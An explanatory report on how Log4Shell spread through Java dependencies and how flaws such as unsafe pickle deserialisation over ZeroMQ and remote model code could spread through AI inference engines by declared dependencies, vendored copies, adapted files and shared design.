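# Log4Shell and the spread of flaws through shared AI inference and model-loading code

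## How AI inference software shares code

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library for Java programs. When it became public in December 2021, thousands of products were at risk, and many of the companies behind them did not know they were shipping Log4j. Developers of AI software also build on each other's code. They install the same libraries, embed the same engines and adapt each other's source files, and some model publishers include Python code with their models. Would one flaw in this shared code affect as many products as Log4Shell did?

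Programmers call the project where code originates "upstream", and the projects and products that take code from it "downstream". Some downstream copies change when the upstream code changes, but others were pasted in and don't.

### From the hub to the product

A published language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and a configuration file describing its architecture. Developers usually upload both to a hub, a site for sharing models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

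To run a model, a user needs an inference engine, software that loads the model, gives it the user's input and returns its output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular engines in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. vLLM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed serve models from cloud data centres, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM covers the cloud and smaller edge servers, and llama.cpp and MLC-LLM run on nearly any device, including phones. Engines are complex because they have to support dozens of model families on very different hardware, and because developers keep adding optimisations to reduce the large amounts of memory and computing time that language models use. This complexity gives developers good reason to borrow a working solution when they find one in a rival's source code.

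Every engine needs a model loader, the part that reads a model's files and rebuilds the model in memory. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* describes how vLLM loads one model, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. vLLM looks for the model's configuration file on the user's disk or, if there is no copy there, on the hub, and reads the model's type from it. vLLM has its own configuration code for some types. For the rest it uses Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. If Transformers has no entry for the type either, the configuration file can point to a Python module in the model's own repository. The loader imports that module, and so runs its code, only if the user has enabled an option called trust_remote_code. Qwen2-7B doesn't need code from its repository because vLLM contains a class for its architecture.

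vLLM next loads the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on, and the weights. It uses weights in the safetensors format, which cannot run code when a program reads it, if the publisher offers them. Otherwise, it uses the older format of PyTorch, the library in which most of these models are written. That format traditionally relies on pickle, a way of storing Python objects that Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes as insecure.

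By this point the user has relied on several strangers, including the publisher, who wrote the configuration file, and Hugging Face, which delivered it. Although the file is only data, it helped decide which code would run. Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle of trust in which users assume the platform's defaults are safe, the platform assumes publishers know how to publish safely, and publishers count on the platform to check and isolate what they upload.

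Once the model is in memory, the engine runs as a group of separate processes. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes an API server that receives requests over the web and returns answers, an engine core that decides which requests to process next, and a worker process for each graphics processor (GPU) that holds its share of the weights and does the arithmetic. A typical machine with four GPUs runs six processes, and a deployment that spreads copies of a model over eight GPUs can run seventeen. These processes must exchange messages constantly, and if the model is large enough, the messages travel between machines.

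The receiving process generally treats such a message as coming from another part of the same program. This is safe only while nobody else can reach the connection. vLLM's *Security* describes traffic between machines as "insecure by default" and says operators must put the machines on an isolated network. Protection therefore depends on whoever sets up the network, who may never have read the code.

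The product, perhaps a chatbot or a coding assistant, sits on top of all this. It sends text to the API server and gets text back. Its developers can work for years without looking at any of the software underneath.

### Why reading data can run code

A running program keeps its data as objects in memory. To store an object or send it elsewhere, the program first converts it into a sequence of bytes. Deserialisation converts those bytes back into an object.

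How dangerous this is depends on the format. JSON, a common text format, can express numbers, text, lists and a few other simple things, and a program that reads JSON just gets those values. Pickle, which comes with Python, can store almost any Python object, including kinds that a programmer has invented. Rebuilding such an object may take several steps, such as creating an object of a particular class or calling a function with certain values, so a pickle contains instructions as well as data. Python carries out those instructions while it rebuilds the object. Whoever wrote the pickle therefore chose what the reader's computer will do, and could have included steps that have nothing to do with rebuilding an object.

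Pickle was built to work this way, and Python's developers put a warning near the top of its documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust." They suggest JSON for untrusted data, or a cryptographic signature to detect tampering. If a program unpickles bytes that a stranger can send it over a network, the stranger can run their own code on the program's machine, which is called remote code execution.

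Many inference engines move those bytes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. A programmer opens a socket at each end, and ZeroMQ handles delivery. By default, it does not check who is sending. ZeroMQ's *zmq_null* describes the default security mechanism, called NULL, as "no security or confidentiality". The library also offers authentication and encryption through a mechanism called CURVE, but the application has to set the options and supply the keys, according to ZeroMQ's *zmq_curve*.

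Two processes on one computer can exchange pickles over ZeroMQ without harm. But if the socket also accepts connections from outside, anyone who can reach it can send a malicious pickle. Oligo Security found pickle used over exposed ZeroMQ sockets in several engines and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

### CVE numbers, scores and advisories

A reported flaw usually receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The accompanying notice, called an advisory, describes which software has the flaw, under what conditions it matters, and what to do about it.

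In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosures, published a disclosure covering three CVEs in SGLang, an engine that competes with vLLM. In two of them (CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060), SGLang unpickles ZeroMQ messages without authentication, but only if the operator has enabled a particular feature. The third, CVE-2026-3989, is in a script for replaying crash records, and an attacker would have to plant a doctored file to exploit it. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 addresses the flaws, and tells operators to keep the interfaces off untrusted networks. Many installations of a flawed version may never have had the relevant feature enabled, so counting them all could overstate the number of affected systems.

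Most advisories give a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated under a standard called CVSS from answers to questions such as how close an attacker must get, whether they need an account, and how much damage they could do. People answer these questions differently. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025), for example, lists scores of both 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical) for CVE-2024-50050, a flaw in Meta's Llama software. The base score, which advisories usually quote, doesn't account for how many people run the software or whether anyone has attacked it.

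An advisory also does not guarantee a fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, records a flaw in vLLM's multi-machine messaging with a score of 8.0. vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it because the flaw was in an old version of the engine's core that had been off by default since release 0.8.0, the fix would have been invasive, and they did not expect many people to use the affected set-up. They recommended using a secure network instead.

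The flaws are mostly familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reviews 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to language models. The flaws fall under 99 standard categories of weakness, including command injection and unsafe deserialisation, and the study found no code weakness unique to language models. This makes a comparison with a Java logging library more plausible. The two cases could still differ in how code gets from one project to the next and whether warnings about its flaws follow it.

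### Four ways of sharing code

The simplest arrangement is a *declared dependency*, a library that a project names in its configuration and that a package manager installs. vLLM depends on Transformers this way, and uses it for more than configuration files. If vLLM has no code of its own for a model, it automatically uses the Transformers version, according to the vLLM project's account of the integration. The library's maintainers control the code, and a downstream project gets their fixes when it installs a newer version. The project can also learn of known flaws fairly easily, since a scanner can compare its installed packages with published advisories. People who never chose the library are less likely to hear about a flaw in it. For example, anyone who installs vLLM also gets PyTorch as a *transitive dependency*, a library that is installed only because something else needs it.

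A dependency can make the software that uses it vulnerable even when the dependency has no coding error. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes one such case. vLLM's developers meant one communication service to be reachable only at a private network address, but PyTorch by default listened on every address the machine had, whatever address the caller supplied. This created a remote code execution flaw in vLLM, where someone checking PyTorch for known flaws would have had little reason to look.

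With an *embedded engine*, a project ships another project's whole program inside its own. llama.cpp is the usual example. In January 2026, Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, kept a copy of llama.cpp in its source tree (Ollama, 2026). Programmers call such a copy vendored code, and it does not update automatically when the original changes. Ollama's developers had fixed their copy to one upstream version and added a small set of patches. Whenever they moved to a newer version, the patches might conflict with it, and someone had to resolve the conflicts by hand.

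Ollama has since changed this arrangement. Version 0.30, announced in Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), uses llama.cpp to run models in llama.cpp's file format, and Ollama's June code starts llama.cpp's server as a separate process. Ollama's developers still choose which version of llama.cpp to use. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the official notes, lists a move to llama.cpp build b12257 on 10 November. Mozilla.ai's llamafile, which packs a model and llama.cpp into a single file, works similarly. Its developers report in *llamafile v0.10.5* that they updated their copy three times in two weeks, and that they are keeping to a tested version rather than matching upstream hour by hour. Google keeps a copy of llama.cpp in its Android source tree, under a label for a release of the Android Studio programming tool.

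In all these cases, only the project that embeds the code can replace the copy its users have. Its developers follow llama.cpp closely, so they will probably hear of a flaw in it, but their users may not. Ollama users, for example, see an Ollama version number and have to find out for themselves which version of llama.cpp it includes.

*Adapted code*, which a developer copies from another project and edits to fit, is harder to track. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* gives an example from SGLang, where a file with the unsafe messaging code opens with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Package managers don't read such comments. If vLLM's maintainers fix their file, SGLang's copy keeps the flaw until someone at SGLang changes it. The advisory will name vLLM, so SGLang's maintainers will learn that it concerns them only if someone remembers where the file came from, or if an outsider compares the two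 projects and tells them. The copy is even harder to trace if the developer leaves out the comment.

The last kind of sharing is *custom model code*, which is Python that a publisher stores next to the weights and that runs on the user's machine when the model loads. It has no close counterpart in ordinary software libraries. A configuration file can describe a standard architecture, but a new feature, such as a new way of encoding the positions of words, needs new code. If the publisher didn't supply that code, every user would have to write their own. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python configuration class. A user who loads the model with trust_remote_code switched on runs that file with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine.

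The publisher of a model repository can change its code at any time, so the next download may differ from the last. Hugging Face therefore advises users to load one specific revision. This protects them from a later malicious change, but it also keeps them on the old code if the publisher fixes a mistake. Other people can also copy the repository, alter it and upload it under their own name, and the original publisher has no control over those copies. Users are unlikely to learn of a flaw, because Hugging Face scans repositories for malware rather than for careless mistakes, and tools that check installed packages against advisories normally skip a folder of model files.

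Two projects can have the same flaw even if neither copied the other's code. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, surveyed 688 AI infrastructure repositories and found that their developers often build the same functions independently. They call the result a vulnerability variant, a flaw with the same cause and trigger as a known one but in a different place. In their leading example, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two tools for further training of models, both pass a user-supplied file location to a loader that unpickles the file without a proper check. LLaMA-Factory reaches the loader through an ordinary function call and ms-swift by launching a separate command, so a search for copied text or the same chain of calls could miss the second flaw. Design ideas can spread in a similar way. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* credits vLLM's architecture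 as an inspiration for AMD's ATOM engine, and ATOM's processes, like vLLM's, exchange messages over ZeroMQ. Teams that start from the same design can make the same mistakes, though this similarity is not evidence of a flaw in ATOM.

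## How Log4Shell reached thousands of products

Most programs keep a log, a record of what they have done that people can use to find out what went wrong. Java developers seldom write their own logging code, and many use Log4j, a library that dates from 1999. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Developers have built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major cyber incidents.

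### The flaw

In July 2013 a member of the open-source community asked for a new feature in Log4j and supplied the code for it. Log4j could already replace placeholders in text with values it looked up. The new code let it look up those values through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which Java programs use to find objects by name, including objects on other computers. The Log4j team accepted the code on 18 July and included it in version 2.0-beta9.

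Log4j looked for these placeholders both in its own configuration and in the messages it logged, which often include text from outsiders. A web server may log the address a visitor requested, and a login page may log whatever name someone typed. If the text contained the right kind of placeholder, Log4j contacted the server named in it, and the program could then fetch and run code from that server. The attacker needed no account and no help from a user. Google (2021) noted that the feature was on by default in many versions. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2021-44228 and has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

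As with pickle, a program carried out instructions in something its developers thought of as data. Testing was unlikely to reveal this, because the feature worked as its author intended. Log4j's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security tests would not have caught the flaw. The Board thought that a focused review by someone who understood JNDI's risks could have caught it in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. *Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula, 2024) quotes a complaint from the Log4j side that the maintainers all disliked the feature and had kept it for compatibility with older software.

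### Four releases in under three weeks

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the flaw to Apache by private email. Software makers often keep a flaw secret until everyone who needs a fix has one. Apache decided this was impractical for a library with so many users, and set out to publish a fix as soon as it could.

Apache's volunteers also work in public, so anyone could read the proposed changes from 29 November. On 6 December the team labelled a test version of the next release but had still not published an advisory. Three days later the Alibaba engineer warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with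 it, had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. Apache published version 2.15.0 and the CVE entry earlier than planned, on 10 December, after attacks had begun.

Log4j 2.15.0 switched off lookups in messages by default and limited the connections that JNDI could make. But the lookup code remained, and in certain non-default configurations an attacker could still use it to run code. Apache rated this flaw as critical too, with a score of 9.0. The publicity had also drawn other researchers to Log4j, and they found more flaws.

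| Log4j release | What it fixed | Flaw made public (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | CVE-2021-44228: remote code execution through text in log messages | 9–10 December |
| 2.16.0 | CVE-2021-45046: remote code execution in some non-default configurations | 14 December |
| 2.17.0 | CVE-2021-45105: denial of service, in which an attacker stops a program from working | 18 December |
| 2.17.1 | CVE-2021-44832: code execution through a change to the logging configuration file | 28 December |

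Teams that had worked through the weekend to install 2.15.0 therefore had to decide on Tuesday whether to start again. Some organisations consulted the severity scores but couldn't determine from them whether their own configuration was risky. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports confusion and "patching fatigue".

Programs on older versions of Java needed separate Log4j releases. Apache's table of fixes lists 2.17.0 for Java 8, 2.12.3 for Java 7 and 2.3.1 for Java 6. Log4j 1, the previous generation of the library, was already unsupported. It had a separate remote code execution flaw, and the remedy was to move to Log4j 2.

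### From one library to thousands of packages

Java developers publish many of their shared libraries on Maven Central. A build tool such as Maven downloads the libraries a project declares, along with any libraries those depend on, directly or indirectly. On 16 December 2021 Google counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central with at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code, more than 8% of the total. The average security advisory for a Maven package affects 2% of the packages on the site, and the median affects less than 0.1%.

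That count was about double the correct number. The CVE entry had listed two parts of Log4j, log4j-core and log4j-api, and Google had included packages that used either, but only log4j-core has the flaw. After the entry changed, Google counted again and found over 17,000 affected packages, or roughly 4%, as of 19 December. The first figure still appeared in later work. For example, *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) gives about 35,000 projects and 8%.

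Only about 7,000 of the packages in the first count declared Log4j themselves, and the others received it through another library. For more than 80% of the packages, Log4j was more than one level down in the dependency chain. A majority had it five levels down, and a few as many as nine. Google did not publish new depths with its corrected total, so these proportions may differ somewhat for log4j-core alone.

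The depth matters because a fix has to pass through each layer in turn. Suppose an online shop runs on a web framework, the framework uses a search library, and the search library uses Log4j. The shop's developers may never have heard of Log4j. When Apache publishes a fix, the search library's developers have to release a version that uses the new Log4j. The framework's developers then have to adopt that version and release their own before the shop can get the fix by updating its framework. If the developers at any step are on holiday or have abandoned their project, everyone further down the chain has to wait.

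Java developers usually name one exact version of each library they need, which makes the wait longer. Maven uses that version unless a different one appears earlier in the chain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, found that about 99% of dependencies in Maven name a single version. In npm, the equivalent system for JavaScript, developers commonly accept a range of versions, so a program can pick up a fix the next time someone builds it. The shop's developers can override the search library's choice by stating which version of Log4j they want. But they have to know about the problem first, and an override works only in the project that sets it, so the shop doesn't inherit one from the framework's developers.

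Log4j was an extreme case of a common problem, in which software inherits flaws from its dependencies. In *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025) examined about 4.1 million releases and found that 1% had a known flaw of their own, while 46.8% had one only through their dependencies. Across Maven Central, a package with a known flaw had on average about 18,000 releases that depended on it directly and 143,000 at the next level.

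Attackers could not have used all of these 17,000 dependent packages, since a program can contain a flawed function and never call it. Mir and colleagues traced the possible calls between functions in about 3 million package versions released from September 2021 to September 2022. About 1.1 million had a dependency with a known flaw, but the package's own code could reach the flawed function in only 1.2% of those. That figure covers flaws of every kind, but the proportion for Log4Shell could well be higher. People use Log4j to write log messages, and on many versions writing one was enough to trigger the lookup.

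### Copies inside larger archives

Google's survey followed the dependencies that packages declare, but Log4j can also be included in a less visible way. A Java library normally comes as a JAR, an archive of compiled classes, which are the units into which Java programmers divide their code. A developer who wants to distribute a program as a single runnable file can unpack the libraries and put their classes into the program's own JAR, which makes them vendored code in compiled form. Searching a server for a file called log4j-core won't find this copy of Log4j, and replacing the separate Log4j file elsewhere on the machine won't update it.

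Developers often alter these copies as well. *Bytecode-centric Detection of Known-to-be-vulnerable Dependencies in Java Projects* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of alteration. Developers may recompile the library, bundle it with other code, or remove metadata such as its name and version. These three changes keep the class names, so a tool that examines the compiled code can still recognise the classes. The fourth is to move the classes into a package with a new name, which changes every reference to them because a Java class's full name includes its package. A scanner then has to ignore the package names and compare what is left, which misses some vulnerable copies and raises false alarms.

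*Uncovering Hidden Inclusions of Vulnerable Dependencies in Real-World Java Projects* (2026) describes a tool that finds such copies by comparing fingerprints of individual classes, because a project's list of declared dependencies can omit them. Google's count could therefore have missed such copies, and it also excluded programs that companies distribute directly instead of through Maven Central. The corrected figure of 17,000 covers one large public collection of Java code, so it gives only a rough idea of what was running in offices and data centres.

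### Products and their owners

Companies built this code into their products. Maeprasart and colleagues list databases, email servers, routers, mobile apps and internet-connected devices among the kinds of software that Log4Shell could affect. VMware Horizon, which gives staff remote access to their work desktops, was one vulnerable product. Customers generally can't replace a library inside a product like this themselves, so they have to wait for the vendor, which may be waiting for a supplier.

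Many vendors did not know at first whether their products were affected. Apache could not tell them because it doesn't track who uses its software, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that there was no "customer list" for Log4j or list of the products that included it. Because developers had put Log4j inside other components, common scanning methods had difficulty finding it, and often nobody involved knew it was there by the time a finished system reached its operator.

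On 13 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to assemble the missing list by opening a public GitHub page for vulnerable products and the available remedies. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch national cyber security centre helped set it up, and many others sent in entries. In its hurry, CISA passed on some outside material without checking it and told readers to verify it themselves. On 17 December it gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. In January the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, threatened legal action against companies that failed to take reasonable steps.

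While they waited for updates, some security teams deleted the Log4j file that contained the JNDI lookup or blocked their servers from making outside connections, and some disconnected machines. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered these measures useful for a short time, but they left the underlying problem in place, and later advice replaced some of them. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Other urgent work, including fixes for other flaws, had to wait.

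Few organisations already knew where they used Log4j, and those that did coped best. Even organisations that kept a software bill of materials, a list of the components in their software, told the Board they had not used it to find Log4j.

By July 2022 the Board had concluded that Log4Shell was an "endemic vulnerability" and that vulnerable copies would remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". The Board based this judgement on contacts with nearly 80 organisations and individuals, and had no count of installed copies to test it against. It acknowledged that in 90 days it had not reached every sector, and gave medical devices and home networking equipment as examples of what it might have missed. Owners rarely update such devices, so if anything the omission probably led the Board to underestimate the problem.

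### How quickly developers updated

The first repairs came quickly, and within a week of disclosure 4,620 of the packages in Google's original count, about 13%, had a fixed version. In the corrected count of 19 December, the proportion was 25%. For comparison, Google found that only 48% of the Maven packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever received a fix. It expected the full repair of Log4j to take a long time, "likely years".

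Maeprasart and colleagues studied how developers responded in those first weeks. They began with 367 Maven projects that depended on log4j-core and found 53 on GitHub where people had discussed the flaw or proposed a fix between 1 and 27 December. These projects had 219 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 354 issues that mentioned Log4j. The median pull request arrived just under five days after disclosure, and developers usually dealt with it within a day. They typically replaced one line in one file.

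So the work was trivial, at least for projects that used Log4j directly. Yet these small changes took longer to get through than the projects' other pull requests. Some developers were waiting for fixes from upstream projects, which may partly explain the delay. Of the 208 comments that the researchers classified, half gave or asked for information, and only five reported a bug. Some developers asked when a fixed version would be available, and others wanted the maintainers of Spring, a widely used Java framework, to rebuild a version with the fix.

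These 53 projects were active and had noticed the problem, and the data could not include fixes made after 27 December. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period. Among 10,650 Maven packages that had declared log4j-core, it identified 2,210 cases in which a package moved from an older version to 2.17.0 or later. Of these moves, 73% came within three months of 2.17.0's release and 95% within a year. Packages that published frequent new versions tended to update sooner. The median delay was 10 days for packages that delivered the update in a small patch release and 109 days for those that included it in a major new version.

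The 95% is a share of only the packages that updated Log4j, because Tanaka and colleagues selected packages by looking for an update. They describe the remaining 5% as packages that updated late or not at all, but a package that never updated could not be in the sample. Most of the 10,650 packages were not in the sample. Some of these had probably dropped Log4j or started using it after the fix, but others must never have updated it.

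Zhang and colleagues included packages that had not changed and those further down the dependency chain. They mapped the dependencies among all 541,753 libraries on Maven Central in April 2023, worked backwards from Log4j, and classed a library as affected if its latest version still depended, directly or indirectly, on a vulnerable log4j-core. Three months after disclosure, 65% of the libraries that had ever been affected still were. The share took 308 days to fall to half, then declined much more slowly.

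How deep Log4j sat in a library's dependencies explains much of this. Libraries that declared Log4j themselves recovered fastest, and recovery was slower at each further level. Zhang and colleagues identified 11,822 affected library versions published after disclosure, and 94% of the new vulnerable releases had received Log4j through another library. In a simulation, they replaced exact version numbers with ranges of compatible versions. Doing this only for the libraries that declared Log4j directly removed 46% of the vulnerable releases, and doing it at ten successive levels removed 90%. Most of these developers seem to have lacked the fix because it hadn't reached them, not because they had rejected it.

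The same researchers also examined finished projects, checking 9,220 Java projects on GitHub that each had at least 20 stars, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Of these, 973 depended on Log4j-core directly or indirectly, and 392 of those (40%) still had a vulnerable version fifteen months after disclosure.

Even so, developers fixed Log4Shell more thoroughly than most flaws in Java libraries. By April 2023, 59% of the known flaws on Maven Central still affected more than half of their downstream libraries, and only 9% had disappeared from all of those libraries.

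### Vulnerable downloads in 2025

The most recent figures come from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing dependencies. Its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that developers downloaded vulnerable versions of Log4j more than 42 million times in 2025, or 13% of all Log4j downloads that year. Sonatype's earlier *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gives about 40 million out of nearly 300 million. Among the ten countries with the most developers, it found that the vulnerable share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India.

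The 42 million figure counts downloads, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerable programs exist. A program that a company rebuilds automatically every hour may download the same file each time. Three cloud providers account for 86% of all downloads from Maven Central, which suggests that much of the traffic is automated. An old appliance that nobody rebuilds adds nothing to the count, though it may be the kind of system that the Cyber Safety Review Board had in mind when it spoke of a decade. The 13% is more useful as a sign of habit. Sonatype attributes it largely to version numbers that developers set once and copy from project to project, and to transitive dependencies that no team feels responsible for.

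Publicity appears to have helped the Log4Shell fix spread. JDOM2, a Java library for handling XML documents, received a fix for a denial-of-service flaw in the same month as Log4Shell, but 58% of its downloads in 2025 were still of the vulnerable version. The comparison is loose because that flaw was much less serious, though developers had the same amount of time to respond to both.

### One library, many hidden copies

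The repair went as well as it did because everyone was using the same piece of code. The flaw had entered Log4j in a single contribution in 2013, so the maintainers could identify the affected versions and fix it in one place. They needed several attempts, and separate releases for older versions of Java, but the advice to users was always some form of "install the newest Log4j", and none of the thousands of downstream projects had to develop its own fix.

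On the day Apache published the CVE entry, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that federal agencies must fix, and everyone could search for the problem under one number. The entry wrongly included log4j-api, which inflated Google's count, but correcting that one entry fixed the count.

Nobody had a comparable record of where the code had gone. Apache didn't know its users, and most of the packages that depended on Log4j didn't list it as a direct dependency. A vendor might know its direct suppliers, but not what code those suppliers had taken from others. The hard part was finding the copies, which could be five dependencies deep or under a different name inside another company's archive. A copy was usually still Log4j, with the same flaw and the same fix.

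## Three accounts of how a flaw spreads between AI projects

Log4Shell spread through one piece of code that thousands of projects had taken from the same source. Three published works suggest different ways a flaw could spread through AI software. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote about Log4j rather than AI, but its findings, if they apply to AI, point to components that nobody has listed. Oligo Security points to files that developers copy from rival projects. Dong and colleagues describe projects that make the same mistake because they do the same job. The three works do not respond to one another, but each implies something different about what investigators should find when one flaw turns up in several products.

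### The hidden component

The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed much of the difficulty with Log4Shell on copies of Log4j that organizations did not know they had. AI software could have the same problem, since a company that buys a chatbot may not know which inference engine runs it, let alone which libraries that engine includes.

The Board found that software bills of materials, which ought to solve this problem, often described components inconsistently and left out version numbers, and that organisations lacked automated ways to use them. A company whose list lacked version numbers might learn that it had Log4j but not whether its version was vulnerable.

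If AI flaws spread in this way, each should look much like Log4Shell, with one CVE for the library. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid counting a product's update of a flawed library as a new vulnerability, and a product's advisory should cite the library's CVE. The library's maintainers write one fix, and everyone else installs a newer version. A dependency scanner finds the flaw wherever it can read a complete list of installed packages, though it may miss it in a closed product.

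A downstream project's own files would contain no flawed code. Their history would include at most a line naming the library, and if the dependency were transitive, it would not include even that. The flaw would last until updates had passed through every layer of dependencies. During the Log4j repair, Google published a list of 500 affected packages that many others relied on, because fixing one could unblock many projects at once.

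### Copied code

Oligo Security found similar flaws in engines from different companies and concluded that developers had copied files from one another, sometimes line for line. A developer who adapts a rival's file for its performance improvements also copies the way it passes messages, and may not notice that this method is unsafe. Oligo Security adds that documentation rarely warns about the functions involved.

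Copying of this kind is common in open-source software, and developers rarely record it. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) sampled 0.1% of the commits (recorded changes) in World of Code, a very large archive of open-source projects. They found 690,500 events in which a file's exact contents had appeared earlier in another project, although about 29% of these were coincidences or automatically generated files. Only 4.25% of the events included any pointer to the file's origin, and 2% identified a version. Even when developers had copied an entire third-party library into their own source tree, they recorded its origin only about 10% of the time. These are minimum figures because the researchers could search only part of each file, but they suggest that a missing "Adapted from" comment is poor evidence that a developer wrote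 the code.

He and colleagues also looked at why developers copy. Of the commits that added a vendored library and included a reason, about 70% were made because the original project was broken, slow or unresponsive. A team that has stopped waiting for upstream changes may not be watching for upstream security fixes either.

In a separate search, the same researchers found 17,314 commits that copied a file with a known flaw. Projects later repaired between 47% and 84% of these copies. The lower figure counts only copies replaced with the exact fixed file, and the upper one counts all copies where the vulnerable version was replaced, even if the edit was made for another reason. Where the researchers could date both changes, the copy changed a median of 640 days after the upstream fix. One project, PointCloudLibrary, had copied code from the compression library zlib and went without a security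 patch for nearly nine years.

These figures cover only exact copies, so they leave out edited files like SGLang's. Edited copies could well take longer to repair, since the upstream patch may no longer fit.

If copying explains the AI flaws, the history of each affected file should show that the flawed lines were added together and match an older file in another project. Each project that copied the code needs its own fix, although its maintainers may be able to reuse the upstream patch. A dependency scanner will miss the copy until someone publishes an advisory for the project that contains it.

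The flaw therefore lasts in each copy until its maintainers find out about it and fix it, and telling them isn't always enough. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a method for finding copies of vulnerable code, which the researchers used to propose 400 fixes to 284 projects. The projects had accepted 75 of them by publication. Some of the others may still have been waiting for review, and maintainers may have judged some unnecessary.

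### Shared design

Dong and colleagues argue that a flaw can recur without any copying. Many AI infrastructure projects let a user choose a model or an add-on, fetch the files, load them and launch commands. These functions combine input from strangers with powerful operations, so leaving out the same check is dangerous in every project. They accept that copying also happens, and they count copied flaws as variants.

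Developers can imitate a program's features without copying its code. Dong and colleagues examined 53 projects for coordinating AI agents that appeared in February 2026 and judged that 36 resembled OpenClaw, a popular program of the same kind. Shared tools can also make projects similar without copying. If a messaging library offers a convenient function that receives a Python object and unpickles it, two programmers may each use it to receive objects.

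Oligo Security observes that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. It mentions this while discussing copied code, but this supports the shared-design account at least as well, because two programmers could get the same unsafe lines from an assistant without either having opened the other's repository.

On this account, each project should have its own CVE and its own fix, and the fixes may look nothing alike. A scanner would not detect the flaw in a project until that project had an advisory. The flawed lines would not match any earlier code elsewhere, and they might be older than those in the project where someone first reported the problem. There would be no upstream fix, so the flaw would remain in each project until someone examined that project.

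### Telling them apart

| What to check | Hidden component | Copied code | Shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of CVEs | One, for the library | One if the code is recognised as shared, otherwise several | One per project |
| Number of fixes | One, followed by version updates | One per copy, perhaps reusing the upstream patch | One per project, written separately |
| Dependency scanner | Finds the flaw if it has a full package list | Misses the flaw until the copying project has an advisory | Misses the flaw until the project has an advisory |
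| File history | A line naming the library, or nothing | Flawed lines that match an older file elsewhere | Flawed lines with no earlier match |
| How long the flaw lasts | Until updates pass through every layer | Until the maintainers of each copy learn of it and act | Until someone examines each project |

The number of CVEs is a poor way to distinguish copying from shared design. The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign CVEs to use a single one when products share the vulnerable code, and separate ones when the products don't share it or the organisations are uncertain. An adapted file with no comment about its origin could easily leave them uncertain, and the copied flaw would then get separate CVEs, just as two independent mistakes would.

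Under another rule, if someone else's feature can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE. Python's pickle module is safe with trusted data, so if ten teams each choose to unpickle untrusted messages, they should receive ten CVEs, even though they all rely on the same module. The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and do not apply to earlier CVEs, which followed earlier versions.

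Different fixes are weak evidence too, because two teams with the same copied file can choose different repairs. File history is more useful because it shows how closely the code matches and which project had it first. But a developer can rewrite a copy until little of the original text remains. *VulCoCo* uses a standard scale of code similarity that runs from exact copies, through renamed and restructured ones, to code that does the same thing in a different way. With that last kind, it is impossible to tell from the text alone whether the developer started from someone else's file.

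One flaw can also spread in more than one way. GDAL, a library for geographic data, contains a copy of the image library LibTIFF. According to He and colleagues, GDAL's developers updated their copy three days after an upstream security fix, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL. The flaw reached GDAL through copied code and everyone downstream through a hidden component, LibTIFF.

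### An illustration with invented numbers

If a product sits at the end of a chain of four updates, and each team releases its update 30 days after receiving the one before, the product gets the fix 120 days after the upstream release.

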